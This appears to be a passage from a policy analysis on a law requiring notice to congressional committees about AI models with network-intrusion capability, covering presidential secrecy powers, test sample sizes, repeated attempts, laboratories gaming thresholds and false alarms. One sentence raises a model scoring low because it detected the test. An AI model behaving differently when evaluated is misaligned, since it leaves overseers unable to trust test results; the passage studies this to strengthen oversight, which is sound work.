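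Presidents have long claimed constitutional authority to control military secrets, and a president might refuse to send a notice. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said the executive's power to control access to secrets comes from the president's role as commander in chief. But the case was about one employee's clearance, and the court allowed for situations in which Congress "specifically has provided otherwise". In practice, presidents have accepted similar duties to notify Congress about special access programs and cyber weapons. If a president refused, the committees would have to rely on their control of the budget, as they do now. A president would find it harder to block a reporting duty on companies, at least until officials classified what the companies had found.

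Small tests can miss a dangerous capability. If a model can break into 60% of the relevant networks, it has about a 13% chance of breaking into fewer than ten in a random sample of 20, which would put it below a 50% reporting threshold. Testing on 100 networks reduces the chance of falling below the threshold to less than 2%, but building that many realistic networks takes time and money.

Test results can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 5% chance of success on a hard network looks harmless if testers give it one try. With 50 independent tries, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%, and an attacker may need only one. The law should therefore require results for repeated attempts and with the tools a determined user would have. A low score can also mean that the testers gave poor instructions or that the model behaved differently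 because it detected the test, so a committee should treat "below the threshold" as the result of one test, not a guarantee of safety.

Laboratories could also game any fixed threshold. To avoid attention, a laboratory could stop testing when the model has broken into nine of 20 networks, remove a useful tool before the test, or call a new version an experiment. The law could require a test of every version before more than a few people may use it, and let evaluators choose some of the networks in secret. Evaluators could also compare the official score with the laboratory's logs. If the logs show the model breaking into 17 networks, but the laboratory reports a score of nine from a test three days later, the evaluators should ask why the score fell.

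Lowering the threshold would make it harder to hide a dangerous model but would produce more false alarms. If DOD tested 30 harmless models every month and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the committees would receive about 18 mistaken notices a year. Staff could handle that many if someone repeated each test before the committee spent much time on the notice. With 300 models a month, the committees would receive about 180, and staff could miss a notice about the 40-user model.
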